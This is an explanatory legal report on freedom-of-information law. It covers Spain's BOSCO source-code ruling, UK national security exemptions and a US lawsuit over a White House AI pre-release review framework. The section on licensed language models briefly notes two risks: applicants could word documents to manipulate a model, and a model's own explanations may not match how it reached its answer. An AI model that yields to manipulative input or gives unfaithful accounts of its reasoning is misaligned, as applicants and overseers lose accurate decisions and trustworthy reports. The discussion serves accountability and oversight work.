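The lower courts had treated BOSCO as a tool that helped officials decide. The Supreme Court found that in practice the program made the decision, because suppliers entered the data and passed on the answer. Spain's data protection authority had reached the same view in November 2024.

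Spanish law requires public bodies to give reasons for many of their decisions, including automated ones. According to the court, the reasons for an automated decision are in the rules written into the code. BOSCO did not tell applicants why it rejected them, which made it harder for them to complain and for anyone to notice a pattern in the rejections. A mistake in the code affects every similar case, not just the few dozen that an official might get wrong by misreading a rule.

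The ministry's description of BOSCO could not solve this problem, because a program can contain errors that its description does not show. For example, a specification might correctly state that pensioners on the minimum pension qualify whatever their income, while the code checks income first and rejects everyone above the limit before applying the pension rule. Comparing the code with the law would reveal this mistake, but it would not reveal wrongful refusals caused by incorrect tax records.

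Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) interprets the judgment as requiring transparency for any public algorithm that affects people's rights. That is a fair account of the principle, but it doesn't guarantee access to the code. The court held that transparency "may require" disclosing source code on some occasions, and gave particular weight to BOSCO's role in protecting poor households. An authority could still withhold the code of a program with a less important purpose or a more specific security risk.

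The lack of an independent regulator to check that such programs worked properly also influenced the court. If Spain gave a regulator that job, ministries could argue that the public had less need to see the code. Requesters could reply that a regulator's private inspection doesn't let anyone else check the result.

The court let the government rely on grounds that the transparency council had rejected or never considered, so future requesters may face new objections in court. The court did not need to settle whether a request for a whole program automatically includes a request for part of it, because Civio won access to all the code. The first court had refused to consider releasing only the part that makes the decision, because Civio had raised this too late, so it would be safer to ask for that part as an alternative from the start.

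The judgment does not bind courts outside Spain. The Supreme Court cited Article 42 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights in support, but that article covers access only to the documents of EU bodies, not national ones. FSFE notes that a French law of 2016 requires authorities to release source code in some circumstances, though French courts have sometimes blocked access. In the Netherlands, a volunteer failed to obtain the code of an app that streams parliamentary debates. The Spanish reasoning might not have helped there, because the app does not decide anyone's rights.

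### After the judgment

The government still had not delivered the code at the end of 2025, more than three months after the ruling, and Civio made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. Delays like this are common in Spain. Civio counted 1,266 transparency rulings that public bodies had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, including 324 that central government had disobeyed.

The ruling's effect on other programs was still uncertain in August 2026. Vink (2026) reported in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio was preparing new requests that would cite the judgment, and that its priorities included algorithms used in social security and public employment services. These should be good tests of the ruling because both services can affect people's income. If a ministry had bought its program from a company, the case would also involve private copyright,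 which the Supreme Court did not have to consider.

### What to request for a language model

Suppose the ministry replaced BOSCO with a licensed language model that read applicants' documents and recommended whether to approve them. The court's concerns about unexplained refusals and repeated errors would still apply, but a request for the model's source code would probably fail. If the ministry used the model over the internet, it would probably never hold the code. If it had a copy, the developer could claim harm to its commercial interests as well as its copyright. Nobody could object that the developer was using copyright to protect a program the state had made for itself.

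A language model's code would also be much less informative than BOSCO's. A programmer can follow BOSCO's instructions from an applicant's data to the answer, but a language model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. The code that runs the model could be identical whether the model treated widows correctly or not. An expert who had the weights could test the model, but reading them would not explain why it had turned down a particular widow.

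Other records would answer the questions that Civio wanted BOSCO's code to answer.

| Question | Record for BOSCO | Record for a licensed language model |
|---|---|---|
| What rules does the system apply? | Source code | The ministry's instructions to the model, and any code that turns its answer into a decision |
| Which version was in use? | The code in use on that date | The model's name, version and settings, with the dates of any changes |
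| Does it get typical cases right? | Test cases and results | Test cases, the correct answers, the model's answers and error rates for each group |
| Why did it reject this person? | The code and the person's data | A log of what the model received and produced, with the official's reasons |
| Do people catch its mistakes? | Outcomes of complaints | Outcomes of complaints, and how often staff overruled the model |

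The judgment most strongly supports requests for the instructions and the surrounding code if the ministry's own staff wrote them. The state would own any copyright, and the text would show how officials had interpreted the law. But disclosure could create a security risk, because an applicant who knew the instructions could word a document to manipulate the model. The ministry could reasonably withhold instructions for detecting forgeries, but it would have little reason to hide those that restate the public rules on eligibility.

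The transparency council's 2019 decision is more useful on test results than the Supreme Court's judgment. The council held that BOSCO's test results fell outside copyright and helped the public scrutinise government decisions, and nobody challenged that part. A developer might object to releasing its own tests, but it would have a weaker claim over tests that the ministry had designed and run on the ministry's own cases.

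Those tests would have to be more extensive than BOSCO's. BOSCO should treat two widows with the same data in the same way, so one well-chosen test can reveal a faulty rule. A language model may change its answer if a letter is worded differently, so the ministry would need to test many versions of each case and record how often the model was wrong.

A request can't obtain tests that the ministry never ran. A 2022 Spanish equality law directs public bodies to promote bias assessments of the algorithms they use for decisions, including their design and training data, but only "where technically feasible". A contract that requires testing before launch and after every model change would be more reliable.

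EU data protection law gives people subject to fully automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Tribunal Supremo noted that this differs from a right to source code. For someone turned down by a language model, an accurate log would probably be more useful than source code, because it could show that the model had misread a pension letter. An explanation generated by the model would be less reliable, since it may not match how the model reached its answer. Journalists looking for a pattern would need many such logs with the personal details removed, and could get them only if the ministry had kept them.

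## UK assessments withheld on national security grounds

Spain's Supreme Court ruled that the government could not use a security risk that all programs share to justify withholding BOSCO's code. British departments can withhold information more easily if they can connect the risk to national security, because tribunals are reluctant to overrule officials on that subject. The most useful recent rulings concern reports on extremism, online disinformation and checks on private flights. None involved tests of an AI model, but those tests raise the same difficulty, because publishing an assessment of a threat can help the people behind it.

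### When secrecy is "required"

Section 24 covers information only if withholding it is "required" to safeguard national security. Unlike the American exemption for classified records, it does not depend on whether officials have marked a document secret. Tribunals take "required" to mean reasonably necessary. *Section 24*, the ICO's guide for public authorities, places that standard between useful and absolutely essential. The authority needs a clear basis for arguing that release would do damage, and it cannot rely only on the document being about terrorism or defence.

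The damage can be indirect, and the authority does not have to show that an attack is coming. The guidance cites a request for details of the vehicles at West Yorkshire Fire and Rescue Service, which also ran a national control centre for major incidents. The service feared that someone would clone a vehicle to get into its headquarters. It had no evidence of a plot, but the Commissioner accepted that the centre was a realistic target and the method plausible.

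Once the exemption applies, the requester has to win the argument on the public interest. A three-judge panel of the Upper Tribunal summarised the principles in *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office v Information Commissioner, Williams and Others* (2021). A tribunal should think very carefully before overriding the sincere views of the authorities responsible for security, and a grave danger can justify secrecy even if it is unlikely to happen. *Kalman*, a 2010 case about airport security, illustrates the second point. The requester wanted the government's directions on searching passengers, and argued that people should be able to read rules that it was a crime to obstruct. The First-tier Tribunal thought this argument was valid, but decided that even a low risk of helping someone attack an aircraft outweighed it.

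A department could apply the same reasoning to an AI evaluation that had a small chance of helping someone build a weapon. A requester would probably do better to dispute whether the document could plausibly help at all. A fanciful risk does not meet the "reasonably necessary" standard, and in that case the public interest test does not arise.

### Evidence the requester cannot see

The Commissioner's staff normally read the withheld information. In rare cases they may instead rely on a reasoned explanation from officials with long experience of security work. A ministerial certificate, which settles whether section 24 applies, can cover information that the authority does not yet hold, so a minister could sign one for a series of future reports.

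In a closed session at the tribunal, the panel questions the authority's witness, partly on the absent requester's behalf. The requester then hears an agreed summary, called a "gist", which can contain very little detail. In the extremism case described below, one item was that the witness had "described the marking of the security class of reports", so the requester learned what the panel had asked about but not the answer.

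### How harmless facts add up

Authorities often argue that a harmless fact becomes dangerous when someone combines it with others, which they call the "mosaic effect". The ICO's guidance mentions a request for the annual cost of the police unit that protects the royal family. The police argued that terrorists could compare the figure with public information to work out which royals were more vulnerable.

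Under section 24, an authority can consider what is already public, as it must under other exemptions, and also what terrorists may already have or could obtain, which a requester cannot check. The ICO acknowledges that this can make the argument harder for authorities too, because they may struggle to say what the missing information is.

The argument can even justify refusing to say whether a technology is in use. Someone asked Network Rail whether it ran visual analytics software on the cameras at Edinburgh Waverley station. The Commissioner allowed Network Rail to neither confirm nor deny holding the information, because either answer could help an attacker judge the station's defences. A similar request about AI-assisted cameras at a station or airport could easily fail for the same reason.

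Two rulings from 2025 suggest where the limits of withholding information on national security grounds might lie. Both came under the environmental information regulations, which apply to MI5 although the Freedom of Information Act does not. Helen Cross asked MI5 for its carbon emissions. According to Cornerstone Barristers' *Information Tribunal considers tensions between national security and climate change*, MI5 argued that hostile actors could use the data to estimate its energy use and therefore its computing capabilities. The First-tier Tribunal dismissed Cross's appeal, as Solicitors Journal's *Tribunal dismisses appeal on MI5's carbon emissions disclosure* reports. But a requester compiling an inventory of England's chalk streams won access to the licence numbers of a water company's boreholes, according to Solicitors Journal's *First-tier Tribunal allows environmental information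 appeal against Affinity Water's national security claims*. MI5's inference was clear because large computers use a lot of electricity. A government body that runs AI models on its own machines could make the same argument about its power bills.

In the First-tier Tribunal case *Atole Timothy Enaholo v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), Enaholo had asked the Home Office about police use of microwave devices that sense people through walls. The Home Office's lawyer said the department would always refuse to confirm or deny holding information about covert technology, however fanciful. The tribunal rejected this blanket approach and said the department must consider each request on its facts. It still upheld the refusal, partly because a technology that seems implausible may be more achievable than it looks. If that reason is enough, few if any requests about covert technology seem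 likely to succeed.

### Section 23 and the agencies

Under section 23, an authority can withhold information linked to a listed security body without showing that disclosure would cause harm. The list includes MI5, MI6, GCHQ, the special forces and the National Crime Agency. The AI Security Institute is not on the list, but some of its records could be exempt because of its work with listed agencies.

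The Upper Tribunal's *Commissioner of the Police of the Metropolis v The Information Commissioner* (2021) shows how far the exemption extends. The FOI trainer Martin Rosenbaum had asked the Metropolitan Police what its Special Branch held about the National Front, a far-right party, in 1974, 1975 and 1983. The police refused to confirm or deny that they held anything, even though former officers had described in a BBC documentary how Special Branch and MI5 monitored the party.

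The First-tier Tribunal ruled for Rosenbaum, reasoning that Parliament could not have meant to protect all of Special Branch's work because it had left Special Branch off the list. The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision, finding that Special Branch worked so closely with MI5 that confirming or denying whether it held the information would reveal whether MI5 had been involved. Judge Markus endorsed fourteen principles for applying section 23, including that Parliament left decisions about "even perfectly harmless disclosure" to the security body concerned.

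The exemption doesn't apply if the information's connection with a security body is too remote, and an authority should consider whether it can separate out unconnected material and still provide something intelligible. If GCHQ had commented on one chapter of a department's AI assessment, for example, the requester could ask for the others. But the requester can't argue that another exemption, with a public interest test, would suit the information better. Markus held that the panel in *Corderoy*, an earlier case from 2017, was wrong to reason that way. The ICO's guidance on section 23 still repeats the rejected reasoning, so requesters can't safely rely on that passage.

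Sections 23 and 24 cannot both cover the same information, so an authority that cites only one reveals whether a security body was involved. The ICO's *How sections 23 and 24 interact* explains how authorities avoid this by citing both "in the alternative", without telling the requester which one applies. The Upper Tribunal approved the practice in 2021. In *Lownie v Information Commissioner and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2024), which concerned records about the Soviet spy Guy Burgess, it held that the First-tier Tribunal had been right not to reveal which exemption it had relied on. A requester may therefore prepare a detailed public interest case and never learn whether anyone had to consider it.

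### The Home Office's extremism reports

In June 2024 Edward Williams asked the Home Office for all the reports by its Extremism Analysis Unit, with their titles and dates. The Home Office set up the unit in 2014 to study extremism that affects the UK, and renamed it in 2021. The department confirmed that it held the reports but refused to release them or their titles, citing six exemptions. In August 2025 the Information Commissioner decided that section 24, the national security exemption, covered all the information requested.

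Williams appealed, pointing out that the Home Office had already released 26 of the titles to Williams in March 2019. The Commissioner then accepted that those titles were not exempt, and the Home Office did not object. In *Edward Williams v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal therefore allowed the appeal in part, but Williams received nothing new because the Home Office had already supplied the list.

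The panel read all 216 titles and decided that the Home Office could withhold the rest. The titles were descriptive, and the full dated list would show which kinds of extremism the unit had studied and which it had largely ignored, and extremists could exploit the gaps. Anuj Mathew, who heads the unit, knew of no harm from the 2019 release but said he had no access to information on that. The panel replied that 26 titles were very different from a complete list. It also accepted Mathew's evidence that the risk had grown since 2019, partly because of social media.

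The panel's ruling on the reports' contents followed from its ruling on the titles. If a title revealed too much by naming the subject, the report would reveal even more. The panel thought that nothing meaningful would remain once the Home Office had removed everything that showed what a report was about. It also rejected Williams's complaint that the Commissioner had based the decision on a sample of only ten reports, because nobody needed to study the contents in detail to see that they would reveal their subjects. Some of the reports were up to ten years old, but the panel accepted that the same ideologies can persist for that long.

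The hearing made public the number of titles and some general information about the unit. The unit draws on published material, academic research and information from partners, and sends most of its reports to security-cleared officials across government. Its findings and the range of subjects it covers remained secret.

The panel's reasoning is persuasive for the complete list but weaker for a single report, because one title does not reveal gaps. Its reasoning about redaction also does not apply to the 26 reports whose titles are public, since the Home Office no longer needs to hide their subjects. The panel did not consider those reports separately. Someone could now request the main findings of one of them, without its sources or methods. The Home Office might still refuse under section 35, which an earlier tribunal accepted as grounds for withholding the contents of the unit's reports.

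A complete list of the dangers a government body had tested AI models for would face the same objection as the list of titles, because it would also show which dangers the body had not tested for.

### The 2024 election report

On 15 January 2025 someone asked DSIT, the technology department, for election reports from its National Security Online Information Team, which looks for false information online that could threaten national security or public safety. The request covered reports that the team and its contractor, Crisp Thinking, had produced in the week starting 24 June 2024, during the general election campaign. The requester also asked how many times in June the team had referred material to social media companies as a possible breach of their rules.

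DSIT replied that the team had written no reports of its own that week. It had deleted all but one of Crisp Thinking's reports under its retention policy, and it withheld the remaining one under section 24. It disclosed that the team had made 180 referrals in 2024 but would not give the figure for June. After an internal review, DSIT admitted that it had not properly explained how the report could harm national security. It still refused to release any of the report and said no redacted version would be safe.

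The requester complained to the ICO in April. On 24 October, during the investigation, DSIT released a redacted version after all, along with the June figure, which was ten. On 11 November the ICO ruled that DSIT could withhold the redacted passages.

The public therefore got a report on suspected foreign interference, including information about a hoax video involving the foreign secretary. It also learned that the team had made fewer referrals in the month before the election than its average of 15 a month. DSIT had argued that figures like this would let hostile states gauge the UK's priorities and resources. This argument was never very convincing for a single monthly total, which does not show what the team referred or how it found the material.

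DSIT had a better case for the redactions. It said the redacted passages would reveal the team's monitoring tools, its criteria for flagging posts, the platforms it watched most closely and how quickly it responded. A hostile state that knew which keywords attracted attention could use different ones. Some of DSIT's other arguments, such as the risk to national infrastructure, had little obvious connection with a contractor's report on social media. The requester complained that the department had reused arguments from other cases. The Commissioner had read the whole report, which offers some reassurance, but DSIT explained its redactions in confidence, so the requester could not respond to the explanation.

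DSIT could release part of its report because the subject, government monitoring of disinformation during the election, was already public. The department could redact its methods and still leave something readable. In the extremism case, the Home Office wanted to hide the subjects themselves. An evaluation of a named AI model would usually be closer to the election report, provided the government had already announced the test.

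Other public bodies have also released part of what they held. The Ministry of Defence at first withheld all of two reports on an emergency exercise called Astral Bend, then released redacted versions. The ICO's *Secretary of State for Defence (Ministry of Defence)* (2025) upheld the remaining redactions under the exemptions for defence and personal data. The House of Commons released some information about lost and stolen IT equipment but withheld technical details such as the names of IT systems, according to the ICO's *Section 24*. Requesters therefore have reason to challenge a claim that a security report can't be redacted, although the Commissioner may not order further disclosure and a challenge can't recover the reports that DSIT deleted.

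### Private flights and the limits of deference

In February 2024 David Neal, the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that Border Force was not meeting all the high-risk private flights landing at London City Airport. The Home Office said staff had wrongly recorded many low-risk flights as high-risk. It dismissed Neal for discussing his concerns with a newspaper. On 20 February, the day it announced the dismissal, a requester using the name Stop UK Lies and Corruption asked for the evidence behind the department's denials. The Home Office refused, and the Commissioner agreed that disclosure would harm immigration controls. The Commissioner did not decide whether section 24 applied.

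The tribunal first considered the appeal in November 2025 but could not tell from the Home Office's papers which documents were in dispute or how their contents would cause harm. It ordered the department to provide a witness statement explaining this in detail, but the statement mostly failed to do so. The tribunal allowed the appeal in part on 8 July 2026 (*Stop UK Lies and Corruption v The Information Commissioner & Anor*, First-tier Tribunal, 2026).

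| Information | Tribunal's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record of every private flight that arrived at the airport in 2023 | Withhold | It showed how Border Force rated each flight and why |
| Criteria for rating flights and deciding which to meet | Withhold | People could change their behaviour to avoid checks |
| Staffing levels | Withhold | They showed where checks were likely to be weak |
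| Number and share of high-risk and low-risk flights that officers met | Disclose | The Home Office did not explain how anyone could misuse the figures |
| Share of flights that officers were supposed to meet | Disclose | Neal's published report gave the same information |
| Rest of the draft redactions and corrections to Neal's report | Disclose | Much of it was already public, and some was harmless |

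The home secretary had removed the figures for flights met from Neal's published report on national security grounds. The law on inspection reports allows this if the minister thinks publication "undesirable". The tribunal held that section 24 sets a different test, and that without a ministerial certificate the Home Office had to explain why secrecy was reasonably necessary. The tribunal accepted that general statistics can sometimes be harmful when combined with other information, but the Home Office had not shown how these would be.

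The Home Office also damaged its case by overstating the harm from disclosure. Its witness said that disclosing any part of a draft list of redactions would be harmful, although most of the material had appeared in Neal's report a week after the department refused the request. One redaction covered the percentage of low-risk flights that officers should meet, but the report's introduction gave the figure as a third. The panel became sceptical of the rest of the witness's evidence.

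The Home Office prepared much better for the extremism case, where Mathew answered questions in both open and closed sessions. In the flights case, it relied on old submissions and offered no closed statement. With a better witness, it might have kept the headline figures secret too, so the ruling does not guarantee access to similar statistics.

The panel's distinction between overall results and operating details is still useful for AI systems. If Border Force used AI to rate flights, the share of high-risk flights that officers missed would show whether the system was protecting the border, while the factors behind each rating would show people how to avoid a high one. A requester should ask for the overall results separately from the underlying data, so that the department has to explain what harm releasing the results would do.

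## The White House framework for reviewing AI models before release

In the summer of 2026 the US government drew up a framework for reviewing the most capable AI models before companies release them. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group that campaigns and litigates against authoritarian government, asked to see the rules. On 30 October a White House office replied that it had found 60 pages and would release none of them. The group's lawsuit is probably the most direct test yet of whether freedom of information law covers the government's oversight of frontier models.

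### The order and the clearinghouse

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to develop, among other things, a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

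The order also called for a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other outsiders, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would also get the model early. The order describes the testing process, but not the framework, as classified. It also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

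The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. But events that June gave developers a reason to cooperate. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), on 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued a directive that made Anthropic suspend two models worldwide within 90 minutes. The bureau first restored one model to partners it did not name, then lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI also agreed in late June to limit new models to partners the government had vetted.

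The order separately required a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. The White House (2026) launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE. The announcement said the clearinghouse used "existing authorities and resources", but did not name those authorities or any participating company.

On 3 August an unnamed official told the news site Axios that the framework was finished but that the White House would not publish it. The official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day the White House went through the framework with selected companies. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) cites further Axios reporting that the framework covers only closed models, which developers do not release for others to download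 and run. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access and restrict its own employees' use.

The public may have been losing another source of information at the same time. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

### The requests and the lawsuit

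On 7 August Protect Democracy sent almost identical requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the text of the framework, the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE, and records identifying each programme's legal authority and the companies involved.

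The group also asked for expedited processing, which moves a request ahead of others. An agency must decide within ten calendar days whether to grant it. A requester whose main activity is informing the public qualifies by showing an urgent need to tell people about a government activity. ONCD replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The science office asked the group to deliver the request another way. The Treasury and the bureau did not answer in time.

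Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked for an injunction requiring the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and, by the end of the month, to release records with a Vaughn index for anything they withheld. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy argues that the public should not have to trust an administration with a history of using regulation to reward and punish companies. Gold reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) that more than two dozen groups from left and right had asked the White House to publish the document. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the groups warned of a loss of public trust. The signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress.

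The test for urgency comes from *Al-Fayed v. CIA* (2001). The federal appeals court in Washington asked whether the subject was of pressing public concern, whether delay would damage an important interest, and whether the request was about federal activity. The requesters, who wanted records about the deaths of Princess Diana and Dodi Fayed, lost because the deaths had happened several years earlier.

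Later requesters were more successful when they could cite a deadline. As Protect Democracy told the court, judges had ordered faster processing of records about voting rights enforcement before parts of the Voting Rights Act expired, and of census records before the count ended. In 2006 the district court presumed that an agency should produce expedited records within 20 days, though the agency can rebut this.

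Protect Democracy gave three reasons for urgency. First, GOLD EAGLE depended on legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats, which were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed them. Second, developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months under rules that outsiders could not check. Third, investors and businesses needed information to make decisions. Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that test AI systems, told the court that investors can price in a burdensome regulation, but not if they cannot read it. Arthur Rothrock's legal software company had lost access to Anthropic's models in June without warning, and did not know whether its competitors were among the trusted partners.

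The expiry date was the strongest of these arguments because it resembled the deadlines in the earlier cases. A California senator's evidence about pending state bills was weaker. The state's constitution generally bars the legislature from passing bills after 31 August in an even-numbered year, so the deadline for most bills had passed the day before the group sued.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the injunction. On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories. The government later produced a Vaughn index, which gave the group an itemised answer 12 weeks after its original request. In American Oversight's Palantir case, four of the five agencies had released nothing after ten months. Agencies usually prepare a Vaughn index only when they ask a judge to rule, so getting one this early was a gain, even though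 the government refused to release any of the records.

### Which White House bodies must answer

*EPIC v. National Security Commission on AI* (2019) is the closest earlier case about federal AI policy. Congress created the commission in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for national security. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. When the privacy group EPIC asked for the commission's records, the government argued that the commission was not an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act because it only gave advice.

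Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument in December 2019. The Act covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had designated the commission an independent establishment. He also refused to dismiss EPIC's claim for expedited processing. According to Protect Democracy, he credited the argument that the government itself was prioritizing AI and that AI policy could reshape privacy and human rights.

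That ruling let EPIC's claims proceed but did not decide whether any particular record was exempt. EPIC later obtained some of the commission's documents, including a presentation on China's technology industry. In June 2020 the judge held that the commission also had to follow a separate law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings. McFadden's reasoning depended on how Congress had described the commission, so a group that the White House sets up informally would not necessarily fall under either law.

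The Supreme Court has held that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's immediate staff or White House units whose only job is to advise and assist the president. The appeals court in Washington applied that exclusion to the National Security Council in 1996. But in 1971 it had held that the predecessor of the White House science office was an agency subject to the Act, because the office evaluated federal research as well as advising the president.

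The Freedom of Information Act probably covers ONCD too. Congress created the office to coordinate cyber policy. America First Legal, a conservative group, sued its director under the Act in February 2026, and in March ONCD proposed its own rules for handling requests. ONCD also answered Protect Democracy with a list of exemptions, which makes it harder to argue later that the Act does not apply.

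Requesters can ask agencies outside the White House for records. The executive order made the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security responsible for designing the framework, and the Freedom of Information Act covers all three. Protect Democracy sued only the Treasury. A request to Homeland Security's cyber agency might produce other versions of the framework or instructions for staff, although the same exemptions would probably apply.

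### What the government withheld

ONCD replied on behalf of all four agencies. The fullest published account of the reply is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which describes the letter and index that Protect Democracy posted online. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* separately reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

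| Records | Length | Dates in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 pages | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 records, all emails except one Commerce Department letter, telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

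Even without the records, the index shows that officials were approving trusted partners by 25 June, more than five weeks before the date on the framework, so they must have used some earlier or informal procedure. They were still approving partners in mid-September, which means the system was in use and not just a plan.

Protect Democracy had asked for records that disclosed the terms of taking part in GOLD EAGLE to AI companies, but the government's index lists none. Officials may have explained the terms in meetings, or given written terms only to banks and other infrastructure companies, which the narrowed request did not cover. The search may also have missed records. Protect Democracy can challenge the search separately from the exemptions, and the agencies would then have to describe where they looked.

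The government needs only one valid exemption to withhold each passage. It could lose on Exemptions 3 and 5 and still keep the framework secret under Exemption 1.

### Classifying a record after someone asks for it

Exemption 1 applies only to information that officials have properly classified. The remark to Axios suggests that officials had not classified the framework by 3 August. If they had, the company representatives who saw it the next day would normally have needed security clearances.

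Officials can classify a record after receiving a request for it. Executive Order 13526, President Obama's 2009 order on classification, allows this if the government has not officially released the information. Officials must consider each document individually, and the head of the agency, the deputy head or a designated senior official must take part in the work or direct it. As with any classification, the information must fall into a listed category, such as the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security, and an authorised official must be able to identify or describe the damage that release could cause. Officials may not classify information to avoid embarrassment, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection.

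The date of classification could therefore matter. If officials classified the framework before 3 August, the person who spoke to Axios was mistaken or was talking about something else. If they classified it after 7 August, the government must show that someone senior enough reviewed it. It should also have to explain why a text it had recently shown to companies was too dangerous for the public to read.

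The letter says that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", according to Bot Mutiny. That phrase matches neither the 2009 order's standard for Top Secret information, "exceptionally grave damage", nor its standard for Secret, "serious damage". This may be careless drafting, but Protect Democracy could reasonably ask which level officials chose and when.

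The government has good answers to the argument that the framework was unclassified. Courts generally do not treat an anonymous official's remark to a reporter as an official disclosure, and showing a document to a few outsiders does not amount to releasing it to the public. In *Center for International Environmental Law v. Office of the U.S. Trade Representative* (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington let the government withhold a classified paper that it had shared with more than 30 other governments during trade talks. The judges accepted that disclosure could limit American negotiators' options, although the talks had collapsed years earlier. In *Goldberg v. Department of State* (1987), the same court upheld the classification of ambassadors' answers to a questionnaire, even though officials had classified the answers only after someone requested them.

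These cases show how far judges defer to officials on secrecy, but the trade paper is a weak comparison. Governments expect each other to keep negotiating positions confidential, and breaking that expectation may damage future talks. A framework that tells companies how to submit a model for review is closer to a set of instructions. It could still contain sensitive passages, such as the classified threshold for a covered model or an explanation of how the government protects a model from theft during the review. Protect Democracy has said that it does not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds, so the government could remove those details without withholding anything the group asked for.

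The security argument is stronger for the trusted partners. A list of organisations with early access to a model that is good at hacking would help foreign spies choose whom to attack. Rothrock told the court that there were reportedly about a hundred partners. The government justifies withholding the names by saying it derived them from confidential customer lists, which also supports its claim under Exemption 4 for commercial information. Neither argument obviously covers the number of partners, the kinds of organisation on the list or whether any are foreign governments. Those facts would show a good deal about how officials use their power without identifying any customer.

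### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3. The Act encourages companies to tell the government about cyberattacks by protecting them from some lawsuits and keeping what they share confidential. The Department of Justice publishes a list of laws that courts have accepted under Exemption 3, and notes that courts sometimes disagree about them. The 2015 Act should easily qualify, because it expressly requires agencies to withhold certain information under this exemption. It is less clear whether the Act covers these records.

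The Act protects a "cyber threat indicator" or "defensive measure" shared with the federal government under the Act's terms. A threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a pattern of suspicious network traffic or a way of exploiting a software flaw. A defensive measure is something applied to a computer system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat. A bank's report to GOLD EAGLE about a flaw in the bank's payment software would probably qualify.

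A government policy on reviewing AI models does not fit either definition easily. The government also wrote the framework and shared it with companies, while the protection covers information that companies share with the government. Congress could have protected every document about cyber cooperation but chose narrower wording.

The government's best reply would be that rules for isolating a powerful model and logging access to it are procedures for protecting computer systems, since the definition of a defensive measure includes the word "procedure". It could add that some of the text came from industry. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that ONCD circulated a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the companies jointly submitted edits. If those edits described specific security controls, the Act might protect those passages, but it would not protect a sentence setting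 a 30-day review period merely because a company had suggested it.

The argument looks even weaker for the 28 records about trusted partners, because a customer's name does not describe a threat and approving that customer for early access does not secure a computer. The government would need to show that particular emails also contained technical information about attacks or defences.

Information shared while the Act was in force stays protected after the Act lapses, so Protect Democracy could not defeat this exemption simply by pointing to the expiry date.

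### Whether a finished policy can be deliberative

The letter invokes three privileges to justify using Exemption 5. They cover deliberations before a decision, communications with lawyers, and presidential communications.

The first exemption looks difficult to apply to the framework, which the official who spoke to Axios described as complete. Officials were also approving partners for early access both before and after the framework's date. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exemption does not protect the final opinions and policies that an agency applies, because otherwise agencies could govern by secret law. The government could answer that a voluntary framework is not law and binds nobody. That is true of a developer that declines to take part, but it is less convincing for a software company that cannot use a new model because officials chose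 other firms as trusted partners.

Sharing the text with companies creates another problem, because Exemption 5 covers only communications within or between agencies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to letters between the Interior Department and Native American tribes that were competing with others for scarce water. The tribes were advising the department in their own interests, unlike a consultant hired to help it. AI companies suggesting changes to rules for their own products are in a similar position. The ruling should therefore make it hard to withhold the companies' edits under Exemption 5, although Exemption 4 could still apply.

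The presidential communications privilege is the government's best option for withholding records. It can cover a whole document, including facts and final decisions, if the document reflects advice to the president or discussions among the president's close advisers. The framework came out of a presidential order that required agencies to consult the White House chief of staff.

Two earlier rulings suggest that this will not be enough. In *In re Sealed Case* (1997), the Washington appeals court held that the White House had given up the privilege for specific documents it had voluntarily shown to outsiders. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal district judge ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid. The directive was final and unclassified, and officials had distributed it well beyond the president's advisers. The framework went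 outside the government, to private companies. The 2013 ruling does not bind other judges, but its facts are unusually close to those here. The main difference is that the government now says the framework is classified, so Protect Democracy might win on Exemption 5 and still not get it.

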